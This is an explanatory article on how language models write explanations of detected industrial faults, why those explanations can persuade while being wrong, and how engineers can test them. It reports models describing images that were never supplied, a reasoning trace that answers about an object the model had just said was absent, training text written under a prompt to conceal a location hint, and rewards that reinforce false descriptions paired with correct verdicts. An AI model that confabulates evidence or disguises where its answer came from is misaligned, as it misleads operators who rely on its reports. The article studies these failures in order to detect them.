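# Why AI explanations of detected faults can persuade without being correct, and how to check them

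## What a fault explanation claims and what would make it correct

A fault explanation is text a language model writes about a fault that an automatic inspection or monitoring system has detected. It can name the fault, locate it, suggest a cause and recommend a repair. Researchers have built systems that write these explanations for products on a factory line, wind turbine blades, security video and robots that fail at a task.

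The written explanation is the newest part of these systems. Industrial anomaly detection, the search for departures from a product's normal appearance, long aimed only to find and locate them. *Inspect Before You Decide* (2026) gives a short history of the methods. PatchCore compares patches of a test image with stored features from normal images. WinCLIP matches image features against written prompts, so it can work on a product without any sample images. Multimodal language models, which take images, video or sensor plots as well as text and answer in text, then added descriptions and analysis of the defect.

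### From a flag to a paragraph

Systems usually produce a fault explanation in three steps. A detector computes a score for the image and turns it into a yes-or-no verdict on whether a fault is present. A localizer marks the location with a box or a heat map. A multimodal model then gets the image, often with the verdict and the mark, and writes the explanation.

Malikussaid and Gohar (2026), in *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation*, built a system that detects defects on turbine blades and writes reports about them. Its detector draws a tilted box around each defect and assigns one of four labels (coating damage, dirt, markings, or missing teeth on a vortex generator, a strip that steers the airflow). A small program with no trained parts averages the corners of the box to find its centre, then finds the cell of a three-by-three grid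 that contains it. Coordinates run from 0 to 1, left to right and top to bottom. A centre at (0.75, 0.135) gives 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 and 3 × 0.135 = 0.405, which round down to column 2 and row 0, counting from zero, so the defect is in the top-right cell. The program writes this as "Location: Top-Right / Trailing Edge", which goes into the prompt of a language model. The model then produces a report with a severity code, a repair procedure and an urgency flag.

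The model that writes this report never receives the photograph. Malikussaid and Gohar argue that the coordinates in its prompt keep it from inventing positions that contradict the detector, and that seems right. But the coordinates only make the report agree with the detector, which can box the wrong thing. The lookup also labels the top-right cell of every picture "trailing edge", which is correct only when the blade's trailing edge is there.

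In *GenAU* (2026), a single model produces both the written answer and the defect map. The prompt lists the possible defect types and instructs the model to choose exactly one, so it cannot correctly classify a fault missing from the list. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2026) describes video systems in which one branch of the network computes the anomaly score and another writes the caption.

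How does a picture become a sentence at all? An encoder cuts the image into small squares, 16 by 16 pixels in the example that Vo (2026) gives in *From Pixels to Prompts*, and converts each into a vector, a list of numbers. Further layers mix information between the squares, so that each vector also carries something of its surroundings. Many models then compress the result: the one in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) packs every two-by-two block of visual features into one "visual token". These join the tokens of the prompt (words or pieces of words) in a single sequence. The language model computes a probability for each possible next text token, picks one, appends it and starts again. With *v* for the visual tokens, *x* for the prompt and *t* for the tokens of the answer:

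$$p(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid v,x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid v,x,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains that training scores the model only on how well it predicts text tokens, not visual ones. The model therefore generates a fault's position and its cause in the same way, by predicting text, although a photograph may show the position and no trace of the cause.

Before the model writes an explanation, retrieval searches for documents, past cases or reference images and places them in the model's input. Malikussaid and Gohar's system uses the defect label to search 42 maintenance procedures and adds the closest match, such as an instruction to replace a vortex generator strip within 14 days and inspect the neighbouring 30 centimetres. Without retrieval, a general-purpose model would have no access to such a procedure number. But the search selects passages by similarity,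 and a similar passage may not be relevant. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems and Volkswagen, treats this as the basic problem, since the fetched passage may supply supporting facts or mislead the model with irrelevant ones.

### Five claims about one cable

In an invented example, a camera photographs a cable whose insulation has a cut at the lower left. The detector flags the cable, and the model outputs: "A scratch at the upper right, caused by abrasion during packing. Pad the carton and release the cable."

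This explanation makes five claims, each of which can be true or false on its own. The verdict (there is a fault) is true. The type (a scratch) and the location (the upper right) are false. The stated cause is abrasion during packing, and the recommended remedy is to pad the carton and release the cable. A plant that tracked only detection accuracy would count this cable as a success.

To check any of the five claims, an inspector needs ground truth, an independent record of the actual fault. The photograph can provide this for three of them, because a person can use it to confirm that the insulation is damaged, outline the damage and label it as a cut. But the camera may face the wrong side of the cable, or the image may be too coarse to show whether the insulation is open or only marked.

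A photograph can count against a proposed cause, since a clean straight edge is more consistent with a blade than with rubbing, but it cannot show whether the damage happened in packing, in transport or on the cutting machine. Establishing that takes production records, a confirmed repair, or a fault that someone made on purpose, so that its origin is known. The remedy depends on the fault's type, its cause and the plant's own rules, and the model's confidence cannot replace any of these. Earlier errors can therefore lead to the wrong remedy. If the model mistakes a cut for a scratch, for example, the plant might release a cable that it should hold back.

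*Towards Explainable Industrial Anomaly Detection via Knowledge-Guided Latent Reasoning* (2026) uses the MMAD benchmark, which splits explanations in a similar way, with separate subtasks for detecting anomalies and for classifying, locating, describing and analysing the defect.

Even a visible claim needs a rule for what counts as a match. In *AnomalyJev*, a method for scoring explanations claim by claim, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told their human raters to accept "break in the insulation" for cut insulation, but to treat two words as different faults if the product's own defect list contains both. If the list contains both "scratch" and "cut", the invented explanation gets the type wrong. They also told the raters not to count speculation about causes or consequences as invented detail. This is sensible when the ground truth is a labelled image, which can't be used to check a cause.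 But an answer with the right verdict, type and place could then earn full marks despite a made-up cause, and a plant manager may act on that cause.

### Five properties that come apart

People who call an explanation "good" may mean any of five properties. The table defines each one and gives an invented example explanation that has that property but not the other four. All the examples involve the same cable, which has a cut at the lower left, but the circumstances differ.

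| Property | Meaning | A text that has it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The claims agree with the ground truth | "This cable has a fault." The model received a crop too dark to show anything, and the detector had responded to a spot of glare. The guess is true, but it leaves out the type and place, and the operator ignores it. |
| Completeness | The share of the known facts that the text states correctly | "A cut at the lower left, a burn in the middle and a missing wire." Every known fact is there, along with two inventions that no evidence supports. The detector had responded to glare. The operator finds no burn and discards the report. |
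| Support | The claims follow from the evidence given to the model, whether or not that evidence is true of this fault | "A scratch at the upper right." The model received only last month's report on a different cable and repeated it. The detector never used that report. The operator, cable in hand, finds no scratch. |
| Faithfulness | The text reflects what the detection decision depended on | "Damaged insulation at the upper right, visible as a dark band." The detector did respond to that band, which is the shadow of a clamp. The photograph shows no damage there, and the operator recognizes the shadow. |
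| Persuasiveness | The text leads a reader to accept it, right or wrong | "A scratch at the upper right, caused by abrasion during packing." The detector had responded to the cut, and the photograph shows nothing at the upper right. It sounds like something that happens to cables, and a busy operator signs it off. |

Completeness depends partly on correctness, because it counts only the facts that an explanation gets right, but it also penalizes omissions. A model that writes "there is a fault" for every flagged cable will seldom be wrong, but its explanations will seldom be useful. Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, make a similar distinction when they grade explanations of everyday photographs. One score measures whether the image supports every claim, and another measures whether the text mentions all the salient content. They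 also found that a model's accuracy at classifying the pictures did not by itself show how good its explanations were.

Support is the easiest of the five to mistake for correctness, because software can check it without knowing anything about the actual fault. *Multimodal Coherent Explanation Generation of Robot Failures* (Pramanick and Rossi, 2024) describes a real case where even support was missing. A robot had failed to turn on a television, and a language model explained that the robot could not locate the remote control. The robot had in fact detected it under a book. The paper classifies explanations by whether the evidence supports the text, contradicts it, or does neither. A text counts as supported if the evidence supports at least one of its statements and contradicts none. An explanation that correctly says the television is off could therefore count as supported even if the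 evidence doesn't support the cause it gives.

A stricter method checks each statement separately. *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (2026) describes a version in which a model judge (a language model that grades another model's output) splits the answer into single statements and decides whether the retrieved text supports each one. The score is the share of statements that are supported. Last month's report on the wrong cable would score 100 percent. Some tools are less strict and only check whether the answer contradicts the retrieved text. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), answers written with retrieved passages scored between 0.893 and 0.902 on this kind of check, while answers written without passages scored 0.978 because there was nothing for them to contradict.

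Faithfulness concerns the detector, so it depends on how the system is built. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev ran a robbery video twice through Holmes-VAU, which outputs both an anomaly score and a description, changing the prompt between runs to tell the system to ignore a person in the scene. The description changed, but the score hardly moved. Although one video is only an illustration, their structural point does not depend on it. If the score comes from a branch that takes no input from the description, the description may be accurate about the scene without explaining why the alarm went off.

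Much of the literature calls persuasiveness "plausibility". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use that word for how convincing an explanation is to people. They point out that a generator trained on human-written explanations will tend to produce convincing ones, but these are not guaranteed to be faithful. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, add that an explanation can faithfully describe the grounds for a wrong prediction, or can be convincing but have little to do with the model's actual grounds. They want evaluators to consider actionability as well, meaning how well an explanation helps people make informed decisions and take concrete steps.

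Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. For fault explanations, this depends on who is acting. An engineer who wants to fix the detector has to know what its verdict was based on, and an unfaithful explanation will lead the engineer to fix the wrong thing. A technician repairing a cable needs to know what the fault is and where it is. If the explanation is correct about both, it does the technician no harm that the detector responded to glare. Their paper prioritizes faithfulness because it is about models explaining their own decisions, where the decision is the thing to be explained. That priority applies less well when the thing to be explained is a fault in a cable.

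### What papers mean by "faithfulness"

"Faithfulness" has no settled meaning, which affects how to read published scores. Wang and colleagues use it for agreement with the ground truth, which is correctness, and the form they gave their raters used that label. Lee (2026) objects to that usage in *Deciding Without Pointing*, a study of whether a detector's internal attention marks the defects it finds. Lee calls agreement with the ground truth "plausibility" and keeps "faithfulness" for whether an explanation reflects what the decision depends on. In work on retrieval, "faithfulness" usually means support. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that many researchers confuse faithfulness to the input with faithfulness to the model's own decision process.

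"Plausibility" is hardly less ambiguous. Lee uses it to mean a match with regions that annotators have marked, which a computer can calculate. Herrewijnen and colleagues use it to cover how convincing an explanation appears, which varies with the reader. For example, medical jargon that impresses a layperson may seem like nonsense to a doctor. The quickest way to find out what a published score means is to check what the experimenters compared the explanation with. If they used a labelled fault, the score measures correctness. If they used retrieved passages, it measures support, and if they used the change in the detector's output after altering its input, it measures faithfulness in Lee's sense.

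Even when people agree on that last sense, three established measures of it can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. For one of the three, "sufficiency", an evaluator keeps only the part of the input that the explanation points to and checks that the detector's score holds up. For another, "comprehensiveness", the evaluator removes that part and checks that the score falls. Suppose the cable has a cut and a smear of grease, and either alone keeps the score at 0.9. An explanation that points to the cut does as well as possible on sufficiency, because the cut alone preserves the score, but gets zero on comprehensiveness, because the grease preserves the score once the cut is removed. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general idea of faithfulness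 leaves the choice of measure open, and that evaluators have to justify their choice by the explanation's purpose. They add that some authors use "completeness" as another synonym for faithfulness.

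## How an explanation comes to be fluent and wrong

A fault explanation can be fluent and entirely false, because the model generates true and false sentences by the same procedure. Research on multimodal models points to five reasons a false sentence sometimes becomes more likely than a true one. Three arise while the model is answering: the request assumes there is a fault, the prompt makes one answer likely before the image has any influence, or visual detail is lost before it reaches the text. The other two arise in training, where the example texts and the rewards can both favour a convincing explanation over a true one.

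### The request presupposes a fault

Many pipelines call the language model only after the detector has raised an alarm, so the prompt tends to read "Describe the defect in this image." If the alarm is false, the only correct reply is to say that there is no defect.

*PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models manage that. It paired an object in each of 258 everyday photographs with a lookalike that was not in the photograph, such as a newspaper with a magazine. It then asked ten models four questions about each photograph.

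| Question about a photograph with a newspaper and no magazine | Correct reply | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Is the newspaper in the image? | Yes | 97.4% |
| Is the magazine in the image? | No | 77.8% |
| Where is some unrelated object that is also absent? | There is none | 72.8% |
| Where is the magazine? | There is none | 43.5% |

The first row shows that the photographs themselves are easy. The last two questions use the same templates and differ only in the object, yet replacing an unrelated object with a lookalike lowers the score by 29 points. A model seems to need something in the picture that it can mistake for the false object. On a cable, that could be a shadow or a smear of grease.

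Five of the models could also write out their reasoning before answering. Doing so lowered their average accuracy on the last question from 60.9 to 40.2 percent. In this mode, more than two thirds of the errors on that question involved objects that the same model had correctly said were absent when asked directly. One reasoning trace shows how this can happen. Asked whether a license plate was to the left or right of a street sign, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that there was no license plate, added "But I have to answer the question", considered which nearby sign the user might mean, and answered that the plate was on the right.

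The grading looks sound, since human reviewers agreed with the automatic grader on 95.5 percent of 200 sampled replies. But questions like "Left or right?" are harsh because they don't include "neither" as an option, and a prompt that allowed for "no defect" might work better.

Some models still raise many false alarms when the prompt lets them answer that there is no defect. *MMR-AD* (Yao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models on factory images with a prompt that asked whether there were any anomalies and accepted "No" as an answer. On VisA, a public set of product images, Gemma3-27B flagged 98.6 percent of the defective items, but only 57.3 percent of its alarms were correct because it called nearly everything defective. In a pipeline that explains every alarm, each false alarm would come with a description of a defect.

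Text in the prompt can also make a model miss a defect that is visible in a factory image. *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026) gives the example of a bottle with a visible chip in its rim. Three models recognized the defect, and Qwen3.8-27B gave the correct answer a probability of 98.8 percent. When the prompt included a sentence denying the chip, that probability fell to 10.7 percent. A second model fell from 96.8 to 17.6 percent, while the third kept its verdict at 87.5 percent. One bottle can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that a false sentence from another part of the pipeline can make a model reject a defect it would otherwise detect.

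To test whether the prompt's wording causes false defect reports, an engineer can run the production prompt on parts known to be good, then test the same parts again with "Is there a defect?" as a separate first question. If the model describes far fewer defects the second time, the original wording is causing the false reports.

### The answer comes first and the evidence follows

A model generates each token based on the ones before it. If it has already written a verdict, or its prompt makes one verdict likely, it tends to continue with a description that usually accompanies that verdict, and the photograph may contribute very little. Inspection prompts are prone to this because many already contain the detector's label.

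In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) tested this with 60 multiple-choice questions from an Italian state exam for doctors, all of which required interpreting an image, such as an X-ray or a heart trace. Four models answered each question ten times with the real image and ten times with a blank one, and explained their reasoning.

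| Model | Accuracy with real images | Accuracy with blank images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.0% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.7% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 55.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8% | 77.2% |

GPT-4o lost the most points, largely because it refused to answer some questions without a usable image, which is desirable. The other three lost between 2.4 and 8.5 points, but their explanations did not become vaguer. Given a blank image instead of a heart trace, GPT-5-mini described a slow heartbeat with the upper chambers beating faster than the lower ones, and gave the correct diagnosis. Gemini invented the brightness of the fluid in two brain scans and got the answer wrong.

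Felizzi and colleagues also found cases where a model gave the same answer to the same question with different images, but supported it with contradictory descriptions. If the description is reversed and the answer stays the same, the answer can hardly depend on the description. These cases are better evidence than the blank images that the answer came first, because a description of a blank image shows only that the details came from somewhere other than the image. The researchers report these patterns as examples, without counting them, and note that the models may have memorized some of the exam questions.

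A later study, *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), asked models questions about images that were never attached, in 20 categories from medicine to general scenes. All the leading models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60 percent of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions typical of evaluations, most models did so 90 to 100 percent of the time. Newer versions of a model sometimes had higher rates than older ones, so upgrades may not fix this.

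Asadi and colleagues then tested four leading models on six standard benchmarks without the images, and the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their normal scores on average. They also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the radiologists by more than 10 percent on average, and its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. The wording of the questions evidently contained enough clues to get the answers right, and the model could then describe visual evidence to fit those answers.

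In a plant, a camera may fail or an upload may drop the file, so that the language model receives only the detector's label and the product name. Asadi and colleagues observed that models don't report a missing image and describe an imagined one instead. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images that did not exist, diseases together outnumbered normal findings and refusals. Models used in inspection could plausibly lean toward defects in a similar way, but these experiments did not include factory images.

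It is less clear how much of this happens when the image is present. *Mirage Probes* (2026) hypothesizes that the same mechanism operates in that case. A practical check is to run the explainer on a blank frame, or on a photograph of a good part, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the explanations barely change, they depend little on the image. Repeated runs on one real image can also help. If the verdict stays the same while the cited evidence changes, that suggests the model is fitting the evidence to the verdict. A finer test is to cover only part of the image, as Lee did with blocks taken from normal images of the same product.

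### The model notices a difference and invents what it is

A model can also use the image, correctly detect that something has changed, and then describe the wrong change. Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *SPD-Faith Bench* using spot-the-difference puzzles. They edited everyday photographs by recolouring, removing or moving objects, and checked the edits by hand. Of the 3,000 resulting pairs, 2,000 contained one difference and 1,000 contained two to five.

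For the pairs with several differences, they first asked each of 12 models how many there were. Then they fed the model's own number back to it, for example by stating that there were two differences and asking the model to find them. GPT-4o, acting as a model judge, compared each described difference with the known edits. The score was the share of descriptions that matched a real edit:

$$\text{share correct}=\frac{\text{described differences that match a real one}}{\text{all described differences}}$$

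Lv and colleagues call this score "faithfulness", but it measures correctness.

GLM-4.5V did best, scoring 92.5 for sensitivity to differences, but only 58.3 percent of its descriptions were correct. The two figures were 79.7 and 40.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 82.0 and 39.3 for GPT-4o. Lv and colleagues take the gap as evidence that good perception does not guarantee an accurate description.

The second figure in each pair is more reliable than the first. The paper's main text describes sensitivity as how often a model notices that any difference exists, but the appendix defines it by how close the model's count is to the true count. Under the appendix's formula, a perfect count gets full marks, so sensitivity can't be lower than the share of perfect counts, yet the published sensitivity is lower for five of the 12 models. It is safer to compare using the exact counts. GLM-4.5V gave the right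 number of differences for 67.0 percent of the pairs, but about four in ten of the differences it described were wrong. The second question also takes the model's own count as given, so a model that counts too many differences is pushed to invent one.

The results for removed objects are the most relevant to inspection, since a missing part is a common fault. GLM-4.5V's reports of removed objects were correct 95.4 percent of the time, but it found only 50.4 percent of the removals. Every other model found fewer than 40 percent.

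Lv and colleagues examined the models' attention (the weights that control how much each part of the input contributes to the next token) to find out why the descriptions were wrong. In some failures, attention never focused on the changed region. In others, it covered the right region, but the text still gave the wrong attribute. They also found that the weight on visual tokens declined as the answer grew longer, so later words depended more on earlier words and less on the image. Their remedy, which strengthens the visual weights and dampens the layers that seem to override them, raised the share of correct descriptions from 29.5 to 33.7 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The small gain suggests that declining attention to the image is only part of the cause, or that the remedy only partly corrects it.

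Another experiment helps explain why a model's verdict can be right when its description is wrong. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), researchers chose an object absent from each of 108 photographs and added a vector representing it to a model's internal activations. When the model was asked directly whether the object was in the image, its rate of false "yes" answers rose from 7 percent to between 12 and 19 percent, and a random vector raised it about as much. The effect on captions was much larger. No captions mentioned the absent object before the intervention, but as many as 42 percent did when the vector was added while the model generated its answer, and 87 percent did when a visual version was added to the image tokens. Factories don't inject vectors into their models, but the experiment shows that the same internal disturbance can leave yes-or-no answers mostly unchanged and still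 put a specific false object into a free description.

Inspection examples show the same symptom. In one from Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B both correctly judged a part with a severe cut to be defective, but they described protruding copper and didn't mention the cut. On another part, Qwen2.5-VL-72B reported a dark spot but placed it in a white area. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often such errors occur. *Industrial Anomaly Detection via Defect-Grounded Reasoning in Visual Latent Space* (2026) says the likely weakness is that local evidence of a defect may be lost during the reasoning that follows, and proposes a model that refines its visual representation before it answers.

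When this is the cause, the model is highly accurate on labelled parts at judging whether a part is defective, but much less accurate at naming the type of fault. Without labels, an engineer can run the same image several times. If the verdict is always "defective" but the named fault changes from scratch to dent to stain, that suggests the model has detected something abnormal and is guessing what it is.

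### The training text comes from a writer who had the answer

Developers need many example explanations to teach a model to explain faults, but few exist. Public inspection datasets mostly contain images with the defects marked. Writing explanations by hand is slow, so developers often have a larger model write them.

The MMR-AD dataset shows how this happens. Yao and colleagues collected 127,137 images of 188 kinds of product from 14 public datasets. They removed poor samples by hand, drew a box around each defect and labelled its type. Then they gave Qwen2.5-VL-72B a normal reference image together with the image it had to explain. Because this model often fails at inspection, they also gave it the answer by drawing a red box around the defect and writing its coordinates and type in the prompt.

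The prompt told the model to reason step by step and to include the coordinates in its reasoning. It also prohibited any mention of the red box and told the model that it "can't indicate that we provide location hint to you". The model had the defect's type and location before it wrote anything, but the result reads like the notes of an inspector who discovered the defect by comparing two pictures.

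Yao and colleagues then filtered the texts with a program that kept a text only if it gave the right number of defects, each box overlapped the true one by more than 90 percent (the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover), and the labels were similar enough. A writer can pass this check by copying the hint. Human annotators next removed texts in which the reasoning did not match the final answer. That catches contradictions, but a text's reasoning can match its answer and still misdescribe the image. If the answer is "cut, lower left", a passage about frayed edges and exposed copper fits it even if the picture shows a clean slit.

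A smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was trained on these texts with the hints removed from the prompt, and it learned some real skill. On the MVTec AD images, its accuracy at locating defects rose from 8.9 to 66.3 percent after the full training, which also included a stage of rewards. When Yao and colleagues left out the reasoning texts and trained on answers alone, the final model's accuracy at locating defects was only 53.5 percent, and its detection accuracy was 81.3 percent instead of 88.8. So the texts help, even though their account of how someone found the defect is fictional.

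Training on hinted texts for thousands of images probably also teaches the student to name a specific defect whenever the context suggests one. Suppose a scratch is too faint to survive the conversion of the image into visual tokens. The writer could still describe it confidently because of the hint. The student has to reproduce that description from an input in which the scratch is practically invisible, and training penalizes any other wording, including "I can't tell". This effect is an inference from how training works, and Yao and colleagues did not measure it. A direct test would train one student on hinted texts and another on correct texts that a model wrote without hints, then compare how often each student invents details.

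The same project shows how readily a model will argue for a given conclusion. To get negative examples for a later training stage, Yao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-72B false hints, for instance that a normal sample was abnormal, and required it to respond accordingly. Because these responses served as negative examples, the student did not learn to imitate them. But Yao and colleagues generated these justifications of false verdicts in almost the same way as the trusted texts.

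Like MMR-AD, *M3-AD* (2026) does this. It gave a model another model's partly wrong answer, the correct defect type and a box around the defect, then asked it to explain what to keep and what to revise. A student model trained on these explanations learns to imitate catching its own mistakes from text written by a model that was given the corrections.

The best evidence here is in the dataset's documentation, where an engineer can look up what the model that wrote the training text had in its prompt. If the output explanations go through the same steps with the same assurance for correct and incorrect findings, and never express doubt about faint defects, the training text is a likely source.

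### Training rewards the verdict

After learning from examples, many recent models go through reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers to a question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Li, Yao and their colleagues use a method that compares each answer with the others in its group. For an answer with reward *r*, the "advantage" is

$$A=\frac{r-\text{mean of the group's rewards}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

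Training makes the answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every token in the answer shares the same advantage, so a false description that accompanies a correct verdict is reinforced as much as the verdict.

Suppose the model generates four answers about the cable with a cut at the lower left. One is "yes" and describes the cut in the right place. Two are "yes" but describe an invented scratch in the wrong place. The last is "no". The table shows each answer's advantage under three reward rules.

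| Answer | Reward for the verdict only | Verdict, minus 0.2 for a missed defect | Verdict plus an equal reward for location |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", with the real cut | +0.58 | +0.85 | +1.41 |
| "Yes", with an invented scratch (each of two) | +0.58 | +0.43 | 0 |
| "No" | −1.73 | −1.71 | −1.41 |

In the first column, training promotes the invented scratch and the real cut equally. Yao and colleagues noticed this problem while training their model, which sometimes put the defect in the wrong place and still answered "yes". They introduced the penalty in the second column, which subtracts 0.2 for every defect the model fails to box correctly. The penalty favours the real cut, but the invented scratch still has a positive advantage because it scores much higher than "no" in this group.

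Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *IAD-R1*, tried a more thorough remedy. They first trained models on worked examples of inspection reasoning, then trained them further using four rewards. The first is for the correct verdict. The second is for the correct location, which a program translates from words such as "top left" into a cell of a three-by-three grid. The third is for the defect type, with full marks for an exact match and partial marks for a looser one, down to 0.3 for a type in the same broad group. The fourth, a "consistency" reward, is meant to keep the reasoning in line with the answer.

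The results show that rewarding only the verdict can harm even the verdict. These are average accuracies for models that got no reference image:

| Model | After the worked examples | Then rewarding only the verdict | Then using all four rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, 0.5 billion parameters | 82.7% | 78.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 73.1% | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 7 billion | 85.9% | 78.5% | 86.1% |

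Li and colleagues attribute the drop to two problems with rewards based on the verdict alone. These rewards are sparse, and a correct answer earns the same reward whether its reasoning is clear or chaotic. The rewards for type and location partly address this and improve on grading only "yes" or "no", because they depend on whether two of the explanation's claims match ground truth.

Despite its name, the consistency reward only uses a pattern-matching program to check that the output has the right sections in the right order: reasoning, location, type and answer for a defective item, or reasoning and answer for a normal one. The program does not evaluate the content of the reasoning, so a passage describing a flawless cable, followed by "lower left", "cut" and "yes", would earn the full reward.

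None of the four rewards checks whether the free-text reasoning is true, and the accuracies in the table measure only the final answers. To support the claim that reasoning and answer agree, Li and colleagues show one example in which Claude Sonnet 4 gives the right answer with flawed reasoning, while their own model gets both right. The remedy clearly improves verdicts, but its effect on the explanations remains mostly unmeasured.

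An engineer who trains such a model can catch this problem by scoring the verdict, type and location separately at every checkpoint. If verdict accuracy rises while accuracy on the other two stalls or falls, training is rewarding the wrong thing. Someone who buys a model can ask the supplier which parts of the output were compared with known faults to calculate the reward.

### How much of this evidence comes from inspection

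The two training causes are the best documented for fault inspection, because the developers of inspection models describe the practices themselves. IAD-R1 also measures a resulting drop in detection accuracy, but neither project counts the resulting false explanations.

Inspection research has published examples of invented defect types, but the rates come from edited everyday photographs. The evidence on presupposed objects also comes from everyday photographs, except for the general models' excess alarms and the single chipped bottle. Support for the tendency to fit evidence to an answer comes mainly from medical questions, and also from tests without images in other fields. It is an inference that these causes operate the same way on a production line.

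Their rates could be higher or lower there. An inspection system can supply a normal reference image, which an everyday photograph lacks, and Yao and colleagues found that this improved accuracy. But defects are often small, and general-purpose models have had little training on them. A plant therefore has to measure its own rates, and the figures above are useful mainly for deciding what to test.

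### How errors multiply along the chain

A complete explanation needs several things to go right in sequence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system inspects 1,000 defective cables. It detects the fault in 90 percent of them, gives the right location for 80 percent of those, and correctly explains 70 percent of the ones it has located:

$$0.90 \times 0.80 \times 0.70 = 0.504$$

The system therefore writes 900 explanations, of which 720 give the right location. Only 504 are right throughout, and the other 396, or 44 percent, contain at least one error. A report of "90 percent accuracy" would be true of the detector but not of the explanations. All 900 can read equally well, because the model writes as smoothly about a wrong location as about a right one.

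Multiplying the rates works because each rate applies only to the cables that passed the step before. Published rates often cover the whole test set instead, and then the product may be wrong. If detection, location and explanation were each right for 90, 80 and 70 percent of all 1,000 cables, the share with all three right could be anywhere from 40 to 70 percent. It would be 70 percent if the failures overlapped as much as possible, and 40 percent if no cable had more than one failure. To find the actual share, an evaluator has to count the cables for which all three were right.

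Measured results suggest that the invented 80 percent for location is too high for general-purpose models. On VisA, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-5 gave the right verdict for 65.8 percent of images but scored only 18.5 percent for location, even though they accepted any box that overlapped the true one by at least 10 percent. Their specially trained model reached 74.9 percent for verdicts and 36.4 percent for location. Models also have difficulty with spatial questions outside factories. In *SPATIALAB*, Wasi, Faisal and colleagues (2026) asked open-ended questions about the positions, sizes and arrangement of objects in realistic scenes. The best model they tested, GPT-5-mini, answered 40.9 percent correctly, compared with 64.9 percent for people.

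## Why reading an explanation does not show whether it is right

Experiments suggest that people mostly can't spot a wrong explanation from its text alone. A technician may therefore not be able to discard the bad explanations and act on the rest, which makes it more important how often models write bad ones. Readers do better when they have something to check an explanation against, although that can mislead them too.

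### Feeling informed and deciding correctly

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment, conducted in August 2026, on how model-written explanations affect people's feelings of understanding and trust. The researchers recruited 128 people online. About nine in ten had a university degree, but none were chosen for technical expertise. Each participant looked at seven charts or heat maps showing what drove a model's predictions, once without an explanation and once with one written by GPT-5.6 Sol. One showed a circuit board with a heat map over a suspected defect. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how well they understood the model and how far they trusted its prediction.

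With the text, perceived understanding rose by 0.35 points, from 3.61 to 3.96, and perceived trust rose by 0.26, from 3.76 to 4.01. Perceived understanding rose most for the circuit board, by 0.53 points, though the differences between the seven cases could be due to chance. People who felt they understood more also tended to trust more.

The experiment did not measure whether participants understood the charts correctly, could find an error, or would have followed a wrong prediction. Truss and colleagues acknowledge this and say the text may have helped people understand, or may have sounded logical enough to create an illusion of understanding. Their data fit both interpretations. They also did not test deliberately false explanations. The text about the circuit board ended with figures on how much heat maps had helped inspectors in an earlier study, because the prompt asked for such figures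 where available. These figures could raise trust without adding information about this particular board.

A plant that pilots an explanation system may well gather ratings of this kind because they are easy to collect. But they can be completely unrelated to the quality of people's decisions.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 adults in the United States difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional assistant answered each question, correctly half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. When there was an explanation but no sources, participants rated the quality of the justification almost the same for correct answers (5.52 out of 7) as for wrong ones (5.51).

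Their decisions were as follows:

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong. The table is therefore more useful for comparing rows than for estimating how often people believe false statements in general. Adding an explanation raised agreement in both columns. It also made people less likely to say they would ask a follow-up question, which is one way an error might come to light. For wrong answers without sources, the share who said they would ask one fell from 65.3 to 27.6 percent.

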